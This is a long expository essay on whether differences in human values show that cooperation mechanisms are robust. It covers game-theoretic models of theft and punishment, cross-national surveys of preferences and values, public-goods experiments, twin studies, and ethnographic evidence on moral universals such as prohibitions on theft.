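# What human differences in values show about the robustness of social cooperation

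## What would human differences show about cooperation?

Social scientists use "cooperation" to mean helping other people, or refraining from harming them, at some cost to oneself. People cooperate even with others whose aims they do not share. On an ordinary street, one household may pray five times a day while the family next door thinks religion is a fraud. One neighbour may work eighty hours a week to get rich, and another may have given up a good salary to paint. They disagree about sex before marriage and vote for opposing parties. Yet they all go to bed expecting that no neighbour will break in or kill them during the night, and on most streets they are right.

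In *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*, the philosopher Strawson (1961) observed that people form very different pictures of the best kind of life, among them selfless duty, personal honour, ascetic retreat, power over others and refined luxury. Strawson thought it futile to try to combine these into one coherent ideal, but argued that some human interests are so basic that almost any conceivable moral system has to protect them, with some duty to help others, some duty not to injure them and some requirement of honesty. Anthropologists' surveys of recorded societies broadly support this, at least for conduct within the group.

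It is less clear what to conclude from the fact that people differ in their values and still cooperate. The arrangements that stop neighbours from robbing one another might work for people with almost any aims, or they might work only because human aims, though they seem varied to us, cover a small part of the possible range.

A person's *objectives* are what they ultimately want, including how much weight they give to other people's interests. A *basic prohibition* is a rule against unprovoked violence, theft, betrayal or deception, at least towards members of one's own group. A *cooperation mechanism* is a process that makes cooperating worthwhile or habitual. *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2021) reviews the main candidates from evolutionary research: kinship, reciprocity, reputation, punishment, and signalling, in which people advertise their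 qualities through costly acts. Conscience and law are also cooperation mechanisms. A mechanism is *robust* if it keeps working when people's objectives or the conditions change a great deal, and *narrow* if it works only for a small range of them.

### The social dilemma

Cooperation needs a mechanism because people can often do better by taking advantage of others, even though everyone does worse when everyone does this. The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Bilal, keep their tools in unlocked sheds, and each can either leave the other's shed alone (cooperate) or steal from it (defect). The payoffs below come from Axelrod and Hamilton's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), with Ann's payoff first in each cell.

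| | Bilal cooperates | Bilal defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bilal is honest, Ann gets 5 by stealing and 3 by being honest. If Bilal steals, Ann gets 1 by stealing and 0 by being honest. Ann does better by stealing in both cases, and the same is true for Bilal, so both steal and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being honest. Situations with this structure are social dilemmas. A free rider is someone who benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating, such as a thief who relies on the neighbours not to steal from the thief's own shed.

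A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone. Mutual theft is the only one in the table. Social norms, which are informal rules based on shared expectations about what people do and ought to do, can add another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which an established norm turns the dilemma into a different game. People who believe that most others follow the norm and expect them to follow it too come to prefer following it. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium, and mutual defection remains one.

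Penalties can have the same effect. Suppose the rest of the street punishes anyone who steals from an honest neighbour, for example by refusing to deal with the thief, and the thief loses 3 points as a result. Researchers call this third-party punishment because the people who punish were not the victims. If Bilal is honest, Ann now gets 2 points by stealing from him and 3 by being honest. But if she expects Bilal to steal, she still does better by stealing too. Someone who contributes if others do is a conditional cooperator, and on a street full of such people the outcome depends on what they expect of each other.

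So far Ann has cared only about her own points. Let *w* be the weight she gives to Bilal's. When Bilal is honest, honesty is worth 3 + 3*w* to Ann, and theft is worth 2 after the penalty, since it leaves Bilal with nothing. Ann therefore prefers honesty whenever *w* is greater than −1/3, so the penalty deters her if she is generous, indifferent or even mildly spiteful. It does not deter her if *w* is −1, when she counts every point Bilal loses as a point gained. The penalty would then have to exceed 5, and no penalty would deter someone who would accept any loss to ruin a neighbour.

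The legal philosopher Hart (1961) made a similar point without algebra in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Rules against harming others would be unnecessary among angels, who are never tempted to do harm, and impossible among devils who would destroy others whatever the cost to themselves. Human beings fall somewhere in between, which Hart thought makes the rules both necessary and possible.

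### Two conclusions from one argument

The argument from human differences to robust cooperation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's objectives vary widely.
2. Societies share the basic prohibitions anyway.
3. Cooperation mechanisms explain why they share them.
4. So the mechanisms do not depend much on what people's objectives are.

Hart's own explanation of the shared rules helps show the appeal of this. Hart assumed only that people want to survive, and argued that some plain facts then give them reason to have certain rules. Human bodies are easy to injure, so people need limits on violence. Food and shelter are scarce, so they need some form of property, and people who divide their labour have to be able to rely on promises. The argument doesn't depend on anyone's religion or politics, but it does depend on the wish to go on living, which Hart said could have been otherwise.

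People draw two conclusions from the argument. One is the *tolerance claim*, that cooperation mechanisms keep working among people whose objectives differ. The economist Robin Hanson makes this claim in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a blog post about robots. He argues that trade, contract, law and treaties already keep the peace among people who look, talk and act differently. He thinks the parties have to know what behaviour to expect and speak languages that others can translate, but do not otherwise have to share values.

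The *reliability claim* is that evolution and upbringing reliably produce people who accept the basic prohibitions, whatever institutions they later live under. Child development offers some support for this claim. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, by Kelly, Westra and Setman, describes a human tendency from an early age to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of the local community.

Henrich and Muthukrishna report an experiment in which House and colleagues gave 833 children and 255 adults in eight populations, from Tanzanian hunter-gatherers to residents of Berlin, a choice between keeping two rewards and splitting them equally with an anonymous partner. As the children grew older, their choices moved towards those of the adults around them. Because adults' choices differed across the eight populations, the children's choices diverged with age. Children therefore seem to learn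 local rules very reliably, but this leads them to accept the basic prohibitions only where the local rules already include them. The reliability claim also needs an explanation of why local rules nearly always include these prohibitions.

Either claim could be true without the other. Merchants from a dozen countries could trade in a port where almost none of them think it is wrong to cheat a foreigner. They would still deliver the goods they promised if each had left a deposit with the harbour court and word of a cheat travelled fast. Cooperation in the port would work despite very different objectives, even though upbringing had led almost none of the merchants to accept a rule against cheating.

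The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an opposite case, a community with strict norms of honesty. A single newcomer who keeps breaking the norms meets hostility or expulsion. But if a large group of thieves moves in, people stop expecting honesty from one another and so lose their reason to be honest, and the norm probably disappears. Cooperation can therefore collapse when enough people with other aims arrive, even if the community's upbringing reliably produces honest people.

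In practice, the tolerance claim may depend on the reliability claim more than the port example suggests. Somebody has to run the harbour court, and punishing offenders takes time and can be dangerous. People who leave this work to others free-ride on those who do it, which theorists call the second-order free-rider problem. Hart held that a legal system can coerce some of its members only if enough others cooperate with it voluntarily. Their reasons may vary, and Hart allowed long-term self-interest as one of them. But a mechanism that copes with many unwilling people still seems to require enough willing ones, and their willingness has to be explained.

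### Acceptance and compliance

Accepting a rule means believing it is right, and complying with it means following it. People can do either without the other. A thief may sincerely believe that theft is wrong, and a shopkeeper who sees no harm in fraud may never commit it because he fears prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 1960 work by Freeman and Ataöv as evidence that people's beliefs about honesty, usually acquired in childhood, often do not correlate with how honestly they behave.

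Strawson considered someone who does not accept the moral system's demands but wants its benefits, and so meets the demands only when doing so is to their advantage. Such a person is logically possible but would have to be a skilled and tireless hypocrite, and Strawson thought few people could manage that. He also argued that thoroughgoing egoists could never be the majority, because a system of moral demands exists only where most people genuinely acknowledge some of those demands. Hart used "accept" more loosely, to mean that people treat a legal system's rules as standards of conduct. They may do so out of habit, or from a wish to do as others do, without thinking themselves morally bound.

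The idea of an equilibrium can explain why nobody gains by breaking a rule, but it does not close this gap. Lahno, in *Norms as Equilibria*, argues that a theory built purely on rational choice cannot fully explain the motivating power of norms, roughly the difference between finding a rule convenient and feeling bound by it.

Experiments can partly separate the motives. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, distinguish four reasons for compliance: respect for rules as such, outside incentives, beliefs about what others do and approve of, and concern for other people. In their basic experiment, each participant, alone and anonymous, moved a circle past a red traffic light to a finishing line. Participants started with 20 money units and lost one every second until they finished. The stated rule was to wait for the light to turn green. Nobody enforced it, breaking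 it hurt no one, and waiting used up at least half of the money. Of 4,970 participants, 70% waited. Of another 2,762, who first answered questions that made the cost clear, 58% waited.

Incentives and concern for others cannot explain that result, which leaves respect for rules and social expectations. The result gives the reliability claim some support, since it suggests that many people follow rules without any threat. But the participants were English speakers, mostly recruited online, and a rule about a traffic light on a screen has no moral content. People who follow an arbitrary rule this readily might also follow a harmful one.

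Crime records and trading behaviour are direct evidence about the tolerance claim, because that claim is mainly about compliance. The reliability claim is about acceptance, so to test it researchers have to ask people what they think is right, or watch how people act when nobody can punish them.

### What the argument needs

The argument works only if people's objectives differ. Neighbours who vote for opposing parties may want the same prosperity and disagree about which policies will bring it. Strawson also noticed that many people sympathise with ideals that scarcely show in their conduct, and that their lives are much less varied than their imaginations. The argument therefore depends on variation in what people actually pursue. Variation in the weight they give to others matters most, because that weight decides whether Ann steals in the example of the sheds.

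For the argument to have any force, societies must also forbid roughly the same acts, and their rules must protect a good part of each society. Agreement that murder is wrong is trivial if "murder" just means whatever killing a society forbids. A rule can also protect very few people. Hart observed that slave-owners could be highly sensitive to one another's claims while their law treated the killing of a slave as, at most, an offence against the owner.

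The cause of the agreement is harder to establish. Henrich and Muthukrishna stress that reputation, punishment and signalling can sustain any equally costly behaviour, whether or not it benefits anyone. These mechanisms have upheld food taboos, clothing customs and foot-binding. If they can sustain almost any rule, they cannot by themselves explain why so many societies share the same few. Groups without the prohibitions may have fallen apart or lost out to others. Societies may also have inherited the rules from common ancestors or copied them from neighbours. Such societies are not independent observations, a difficulty anthropologists call Galton's problem, so a hundred societies with the same rule may amount to far fewer than a hundred pieces of evidence.

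It is also possible that nearly everyone shares the objectives that matter here, such as staying alive and keeping one's food. If so, the agreement would come from what people have in common, and would be little evidence of how well the mechanisms would work among people who had less in common.

Even if the mechanisms do explain the agreement, humans must vary widely enough to test them. Suppose that everyone on Ann's street gives the neighbours' interests a weight between 0 and 0.5. The 3-point penalty would keep all of them honest, and an observer could truthfully report that it works on people who differ. But the observer would have no grounds for predicting what happens when someone with a weight of −1 moves in, and that newcomer would steal. People differ enormously in religion, taste and politics, but they belong to one species, nearly all of them grew up in the care of other people,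 and most of them badly want to live. Writers who argue about non-human minds disagree in large part about how much of the possible range of objectives humans cover.

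## How much do people's objectives differ?

In surveys, people from the same country differ in patience, generosity and vengefulness almost as much as people picked at random from the whole world. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, using interviews with about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which hold around 90% of the world's population. They measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, positive reciprocity (returning favours) and negative reciprocity (taking revenge and punishing unfairness). Trust is a belief about other people, but the other five traits are parts of a person's objectives. Altruism comes closest to *w*, the weight Ann gave Bilal's interests in the sheds example.

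The interviewers asked 12 questions, which the researchers had chosen because the answers predicted behavior in experiments with real money. To measure altruism, they asked how willing people were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros or a comparable local sum. For positive reciprocity, people imagined that a stranger had helped them when they were lost, and chose a thank-you present worth between 5 and 30 euros. For patience, people chose five times between a payment today and a larger one in a year. The later payment rose or fell depending on their previous answers, which narrowed down how much more money would persuade them to wait.

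The table shows how much of the variation in each trait is between countries, and which regions have the lowest and highest average scores. Scores are in standard deviations, which measure how widely individuals vary around the world average.

| Trait | Variation between countries | Lowest region | Highest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | South America (−0.21) | US, Canada and Australia (0.73) |
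| Altruism | 12.3% | Eastern Europe (−0.22) | US, Canada and Australia (0.26) |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | Sub-Saharan Africa (−0.34) | US, Canada and Australia (0.16) |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | Eastern Europe (−0.12) | Sub-Saharan Africa (0.34) |
| Trust | 8.2% | Sub-Saharan Africa (−0.33) | US, Canada and Australia; North Africa and Middle East (0.23) |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | South America (−0.16) | South and East Asia (0.11) |

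Differences between countries account for 12.3% of the variation in altruism, and differences within countries account for the other 87.7%. The typical gap between two people from the same country is therefore about 94% (the square root of 0.877) of the gap between two people drawn from anywhere. Some of the variation within countries is noise, because the same person may answer differently next month. Falk and colleagues calculate that if the answers were very unreliable, the true share between countries would be about three times as large, or 37% for altruism. Even then, two people from the same country would differ by about four-fifths as much as two people drawn from anywhere.

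Kindness and readiness to punish also seem to be separate traits. Countries where people are more altruistic on average tend to be those where people return favours more (a correlation of 0.71), but altruism has no clear relationship with negative reciprocity, the readiness to punish, so a generous community might have nobody willing to confront wrongdoers.

The scores have two limits that matter for the argument about cooperation. They show who is more generous than whom, but not how much of the possible range people cover. The altruism questions also cannot separate a *w* of 0 from a *w* of −1, because someone who is indifferent to strangers and someone who wants to hurt them would both donate nothing. That difference determined whether the 3-point penalty would stop Ann from stealing.

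### What people say they value

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, drew on 97 samples from 44 countries and distinguished ten types of value by the goals they serve, such as power or benevolence. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how far countries differ in the importance they give to such values. They used three data sets, covering 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement. Nearly everywhere, people gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and relationships with others. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that members of one culture share with each other but not with outsiders.

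People also tend to put the same values at the top. Schwartz and Bardi found in 2001 that people across more than 56 countries rated benevolence, which includes loyalty and helpfulness, as most important, and put power among the least important. *The perception of family, city and country values is often biased* (2018) recounts their explanation that benevolence gives people an inner motive for cooperative relationships. If so, the most widely shared value makes cooperation easy, which weakens the case for robust mechanisms. However, people can easily tell an interviewer that helpfulness is important without acting on it.

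*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) measured how similar groups of people are on 22 values and attitudes, using answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries. It compared groups by country, religion, age, sex, education and income. On average, more than 90% of the answers in one group had a match in the other. Even a gap of 0.8 standard deviations between two groups' averages, which psychologists conventionally call large, leaves an overlap of 69%. On trust in science, Americans' and Yemenis' answers overlapped by 80%, and Indians' and Libyans' by only 42%, though people in both India and Libya trusted science on the whole.

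Two countries' values can overlap completely even when people within each country differ widely. This would happen if every country had the same mix of honest people and swindlers. The overlap figures are therefore useful evidence against the idea that each nation has its own separate set of values, but they are little help in estimating the differences between neighbors, who have to get along with each other.

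Between 1981 and 2022, interviewers for the World Values Survey repeatedly asked people in 76 countries the same 40 questions about values. The countries' average answers moved apart on 27 of the questions. For example, the share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its latest, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. The divergence has slowed over time, and disagreement within countries has not generally risen or fallen.

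The answers diverged most on homosexuality, euthanasia, children's obedience, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. None of these is about robbing or attacking a neighbour, so the divergence does not show that people are coming to disagree about basic prohibitions. Smaller rules of conduct also vary. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) covers 150 such norms, using answers from 25,422 people in 90 societies.

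### Conditional cooperators and free riders

Experiments with real money test whether people will pay something for other people's benefit. For *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put students into anonymous groups of four and gave each one 20 tokens. The students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, and each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. A student who contributed *g* tokens to a total of *G* therefore ended up with

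20 − *g* + 0.4*G*.

A player who contributed a token got 0.4 tokens back, a net loss of 0.6, and the other three players gained 1.2 tokens in total. Each player finished with 20 tokens if nobody contributed and 32 if everyone contributed everything. This is a social dilemma like the one with the sheds, but with four people and many possible levels of cooperation.

The researchers asked each student to fill in a 21-entry table showing how much they would give for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20 tokens. Each student also made an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would do. A die roll then decided which member's table would be used in each group. The other three gave their ordinary contributions. The students knew they would play only once, so they could not be contributing to build a reputation.

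Of the 44 students, 22 (50%) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and most of the rest tended to give a little less than the others. Thirteen students (30%) were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Six (14%) roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

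The researchers thought this mixture could explain why contributions usually fall when groups play repeatedly. Even without free riders, if everyone gave 80% of what the others had given in the previous round, contributions would fall from 10 tokens to about 1 token ten rounds later.

Forty-four Zurich undergraduates are a small sample, but later work supports the broad pattern. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications and classified their more than 7,000 participants using more consistent definitions. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, while very few people gave a fixed amount above the minimum whatever others did. The exact shares depend on the definition. About 39% of participants across studies are conditional cooperators if the term covers only people who closely match the average contribution. The shares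 also vary by place. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2009 study by Herrmann and Thöni that found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia but a different mix of the other types.

The results also show that a single number like *w* is too simple to describe most people. If a student gave every other player's tokens a fixed weight *w*, contributing a token would be worthwhile whenever 1.2*w* was greater than 0.6, or *w* was above 0.5, no matter what the others gave. Students would contribute either everything or nothing, and there would be no conditional cooperators. Since there are many, most people's concern for others must depend on how the others behave or on who ends up with more.

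The same calculation shows that free riding reveals little about a student's *w*. Two students, one with a *w* of 0.4 and one with a *w* of −1, would both contribute nothing, but the penalty on Ann's street would stop only the first from stealing. Free riding therefore doesn't show that 30% of people are potential thieves.

Baader, Gächter and colleagues had people play 64 different social dilemmas and estimated how much each person cared about the other players' payoffs. Most gave those payoffs a positive weight. In a separate study, people were more likely to return a partner's cooperation when defecting would gain them less or would reduce the partner's payoff more. The researchers concluded that conditional cooperation comes from people's underlying concern for others combined with the incentives of the particular game, and is not a fixed trait. The setting can matter even when the incentives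 stay the same. Fewer people cooperate conditionally and more free-ride when they have to refrain from running down an existing shared good than when they have to build one up. Most basic prohibitions also require people to refrain from something.

### Evidence from twins

Some of the variation in moral concerns appears to be genetic. Researchers estimate how much by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, and both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, the extra likeness is probably genetic. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that genetic differences account for. The simplest estimate of it is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If those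 correlations are 0.5 and 0.3, heritability is 0.4, or 40%.

Zakharin and Bates (2022) used a more elaborate version in two studies with a total of 2,020 participants. They tested moral foundations theory, the theory that moral judgement draws on at least five basic concerns, including harm, fairness and purity. They estimated heritability at 49% for concerns about protecting individuals and 66% for concerns that bind groups together, such as loyalty and respect for authority.

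An earlier twin study found little evidence that these concerns are heritable. On the website The Righteous Mind, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who helped found the theory, objects that the first wave of that study measured them badly. More recent work fits better with Zakharin and Bates. Bates studied 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports heritability estimates of 58% for impartial commitment to everyone's welfare and 42% for willingness to harm some people for a greater good.

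These estimates suggest that upbringing does not make people's moral concerns uniform, even within one family. This is compatible with the reliability claim, because brothers who disagree about how much loyalty matters may both accept that theft is wrong. Heritability also doesn't measure how wide the variation is. If everyone's *w* lay between 0.40 and 0.41, genes could still account for most of that variation.

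### Different aims or different weights?

People may want different things, or they may want the same things but care about them to different degrees. Nearly all the evidence above is about how much people care. Schwartz's surveys present everyone with the same types of goal, and Falk and colleagues measured how people trade the present against the future, certainty against risk and their own money against other people's. People share most of their biology, so it would not be surprising if they recognised the same basic goals, such as safety, food, the welfare of kin and standing in the eyes of others. But the apparent agreement on goals comes partly from the method, because a questionnaire with a fixed list of goals cannot detect one that is missing from the list.

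The distinction matters because people who give different weights to the same goals may be a weak test of a cooperation mechanism. Suppose that the people on Ann's street all care about wealth, safety and standing, with different weights that add up to 1 for each person. A thief gains 3 units of wealth. The neighbours then shun the thief, who loses 4 units each of wealth, safety and standing, because nobody will trade with a thief, come to help at night or say good morning. The table compares three such people with a zealot, who believes that power tools offend God and wants to destroy them. By stealing and smashing a neighbour's tools, the zealot gains 3 units towards that goal and no wealth.

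| | Wealth | Safety | Standing | Destroying tools | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Miser** | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| **Worrier** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| **Social climber** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| **Zealot** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Shunning deters the miser, the worrier and the social climber, though they have very little in common. It deters everyone who cares only about wealth, safety and standing, in any proportions, because such a person always loses 4 by stealing and never gains more than 3. A researcher could study a million of these people and find enormous variety but no theft. The miser is the hardest of them to deter, so testing the others as well would add nothing. The zealot does take the tools, because shunning hardly affects what the zealot wants.

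Having different aims differs only in degree from giving the same aims different weights, since the zealot's neighbours give destroying tools a weight of 0. With these numbers, shunning deters anyone who gives it a weight of up to 4/7 (about 0.57), so a milder zealot would leave the tools alone. Shunning might also deter a strong zealot who planned to destroy tools for years, since that would take food, money and somewhere to live, so unusual aims are most dangerous when a single act can satisfy them.

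Some people give up things that almost everyone wants. Hunger strikers give up food for a cause, and suicide attackers give up their lives to kill others. But most people with unusual objectives still want much of what their neighbours want. This includes most people with psychopathy, who care little about others but usually want to avoid prison. Hermits give up company and comfort for an aim that few people share, and they rarely want other people's possessions.

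## Do all societies have the same basic prohibitions?

Anthropologists have found rules against stealing from one's own group in nearly every society they have described in detail. Rules against violence within the group are probably just as common, though researchers have tested this less thoroughly. Societies differ much more in whom the rules protect.

In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown listed features of human life that have no known exception, among them moral ideas about reciprocity, generosity and property. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse point out in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) that the book gives no data for these claims, and they regard the list as a set of hypotheses. They tested some similar hypotheses against the ethnographic records of 60 societies.

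### The records of 60 societies

Curry and colleagues call their theory morality-as-cooperation. They argue that moral rules solve the problems people face when they try to cooperate. They took seven such problems from biology and game theory, and predicted that people everywhere would regard the behaviour that solves each one as good. Some of these behaviours, such as bravery and respect for superiors, look less cooperative than others. The researchers included these two because rivals who display their strength, and then defer to whoever is stronger, settle a conflict with less harm than rivals who fight it out.

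The evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies). Curry and colleagues used a standard sample designed to represent the world's regions and limit Galton's problem. For each society in the sample, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected paragraphs that the archive's indexers had filed under ethics or norms and found others by keyword search, for a total of 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009.

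Two of the authors read every paragraph and recorded whether people in the society regarded any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then went through the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had found relevant. After the readers settled their disagreements, they had 962 observations, and in 961 of them people regarded the behaviour as good.

| Behaviour | Societies where people approved of it (of 60) | Favourable observations | Readers' initial agreement (kappa) |
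|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 218 | 0.75 |
| Helping family | 47 | 214 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 | 0.47 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 151 | 0.66 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 | 0.56 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 | 0.65 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 | 0.14 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Over all seven behaviours it was 0.58, which researchers usually call moderate. The readers agreed on 87% of their decisions, but they would have agreed on about 70% by chance, because most paragraphs have nothing to do with most of the behaviours. Agreement on dividing resources was poor because the third reader counted sharing of any kind, while the other two counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. The main result still holds despite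 these disagreements, because the readers differed only over whether a paragraph contained a moral judgement, never over whether the judgement was favourable.

The researchers found respect for property in 54 societies but fair division in only 9, mostly because information was missing. The more paragraphs the archive held on a society, the more of the seven behaviours they found there (a correlation of 0.43), and they found no report of people who were indifferent to any of them. Exceptions could still exist. If the 54 societies were a random sample and independent of one another, as many as 5% of all societies could reject respect for property and a sample of this size would still contain no exceptions one time in 20. For fair division, with only nine societies, the share could be as high as 28%. The scoring also leaned towards a favourable result, because the mere mention of "property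 rights" or "family loyalty" counted as approval.

The one unfavourable observation comes from Chuuk, an island group in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed dominance and a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk describe respect for property as good, so Chuuk still counts among the 54. Curry and colleagues interpret the exception as a case where one cooperative value, the display of strength, outranked another. Their theory allows for this because it predicts that people will condemn a cooperative act that interferes with a larger form of cooperation. This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute with a single case, though a society that generally praised thieves would have been much harder to reconcile with it.

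The researchers could record only whether a value was present. They could not measure how strongly people held it or what they did when two values clashed, although they had the impression that societies ranked the same values differently. The philosopher David Wong gives an example in a comment published with the study. Confucius and the later Confucian philosopher Xunzi presumably both thought it wrong to steal sheep. But Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing one, while Xunzi taught that a son should follow righteousness when it conflicts with following his father.

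In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies, including the original 60. They listed words connected with each of the seven values, such as "ownership" and "bandit" for property, and had a computer count them in 9,653 paragraphs. From the counts, they estimated that respect for property appears in the records of 78% of the societies and fair division in 47%.

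These percentages add little to the case for universal approval. A word count cannot distinguish a society where people think it good to help their families from one where they think it bad. It also finds values where human readers do not. It detected fair division in 58% of the original 60 societies, while the readers had found it in 15%. However, the words appeared about as often in the records of the additional societies as in those of the original 60, which suggests that the smaller sample was not unusual.

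### Hitting, lying and killing

The study of 60 societies is good evidence about theft. It covers betrayal in part, through loyalty to the group and the keeping of debts and contracts. It does not cover lying, which the authors leave to future research, and they did not look for rules against assault or killing. They counted some violence as cooperative: avenging a relative's death as helping family, revenge for an injury as reciprocity, and going to war to defend the group as helping one's group. An ethnographer's report that people admired a revenge killing would therefore have counted as evidence for the theory.

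In another of the published comments, the psychologist Paul Bloom suspects that someone who punches a person in the face anywhere in the world will have a lot to answer for. He thinks the rule against hitting people may be closer to the core of morality than bravery or respect for possessions, and he cites research in which the youngest babies that psychologists can test already object to hitting. Bloom also asks what would count as evidence against the theory. He has utilitarian friends who give family ties no special moral weight, and some communities of anarchists reject deference to superiors. He is unsure whether such people refute the theory or whether its supporters can ignore them.

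Curry and colleagues replied that harm is not a basic moral category. They expect people to judge it by its effect on cooperation, and therefore to condemn battery, approve of punishment and self-defence, and regard some of the harm that rival groups do to each other as neither good nor bad. They consider the utilitarians and anarchists outliers, because they had looked for societies with such views in the survey and found none. They agreed that finding parts of morality unrelated to cooperation would be a problem for the theory.

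Both sides in this exchange expect people everywhere to condemn an unprovoked attack on a fellow member of the group. They disagree about whether that rule is a foundation of morality or a consequence of something else, and about how widely it applies. If Curry and colleagues are right, there is no reason to expect a general rule against hurting enemies.

More direct evidence on hitting comes from a study of seven societies. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, read seven short stories to 237 adults, including South American horticulturalists, Fijian fishers, Indonesian rice farmers, Ukrainian villagers and Californians. In the stories, a man

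- steals a stranger's money,
- batters his wife without provocation,
- injures a friend who had hurt him by accident,
- cheats a stranger in a market,
- spreads a false rumour that a rival is a thief,
- bribes a witness, so that an innocent person is punished for a fight, or
- rapes a woman he does not know.

The stories describe acts of violence, theft and deception, but no killings. On average, 95% of participants rated each of the seven acts as bad or extremely bad, and nobody found more than one acceptable.

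Stories that researchers write can only test the wrongs that researchers think of. Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues, in *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, avoided this problem by asking 650 people at eight sites to list up to five behaviours that make someone a bad person. They gave more weight to answers that came early. If someone gave *n* answers, the *k*th one scored

(*n* + 1 − *k*) / *n*,

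so theft scored 0.8 if it came second in a list of five, and 0 if the person did not mention it. A behaviour's salience is its average score over everybody. Theft had the highest salience (0.26), followed by dishonesty (0.16) and violence (0.15). The table shows the leading answer at each site.

| Site | Main world religion | Most salient bad behaviour | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal Tanna, Vanuatu | Christianity | Theft | 0.46 |
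| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | None | Theft | 0.37 |
| Lovu, Fiji | Hinduism | Theft | 0.36 |
| Tyva Republic, Russia | Buddhism | Dishonesty | 0.35 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | None | Murder | 0.34 |
| Yasawa, Fiji | Christianity | Theft | 0.33 |
| Mauritius | Hinduism | Violence | 0.30 |
| Marajó, Brazil | Christianity | Ignorance or arrogance | 0.14 |

At seven of the eight sites, the leading answer was a breach of a basic prohibition. The exception was Marajó, where people agreed so little that even the leading answer had a low score. The two groups without a world religion put theft and murder first, so the agreement probably does not come only from Christian, Hindu or Buddhist teaching. Only 36% of participants mentioned theft, but the others do not necessarily tolerate it. People limited to five examples name what comes to mind, and murder may not come to mind where it is rare.

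Rules about killing are harder to compare. Every legal system prohibits or regulates criminal homicide, according to the New World Encyclopedia, but this is close to true by definition. Customs of revenge are more informative. Curry and colleagues cite a 1992 survey by Ericksen and Horton with data on vengeance by kin groups in 168 societies. People considered such vengeance legitimate in 90 of them (54%), and a moral duty in 38 of those 90.

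Feuds are compatible with a shared rule against killing, because people avenge a killing when they think it was wrong. A feud is in part a way of enforcing that rule where there are no police. But the rule works very differently from a modern murder law. The avengers may kill the murderer's brother, who has done nothing, and their neighbours may think they acted well. What counts as provocation also varies. Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnography of the Pashtun of Swat, in northern Pakistan, whose men considered a revenge killing the right response to any serious insult. People outside a feud can also have mixed feelings about it. In Montenegro, the rest of the tribe badly wanted feuds to end, yet deeply respected a clan that kept seeking revenge.

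### Whom the rules protect

In the study of 60 societies, the definition of respect for property included not stealing "from your group at least". A society whose members regularly robbed outsiders could therefore still count as condemning theft. Alfano and colleagues quote several examples from ethnographies. Bedouin herders were proud of taking an enemy's cattle and did not regard it as robbery. On Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, relatives of young men who raided another village's gardens thought the raids were a good joke and proof of bravery.

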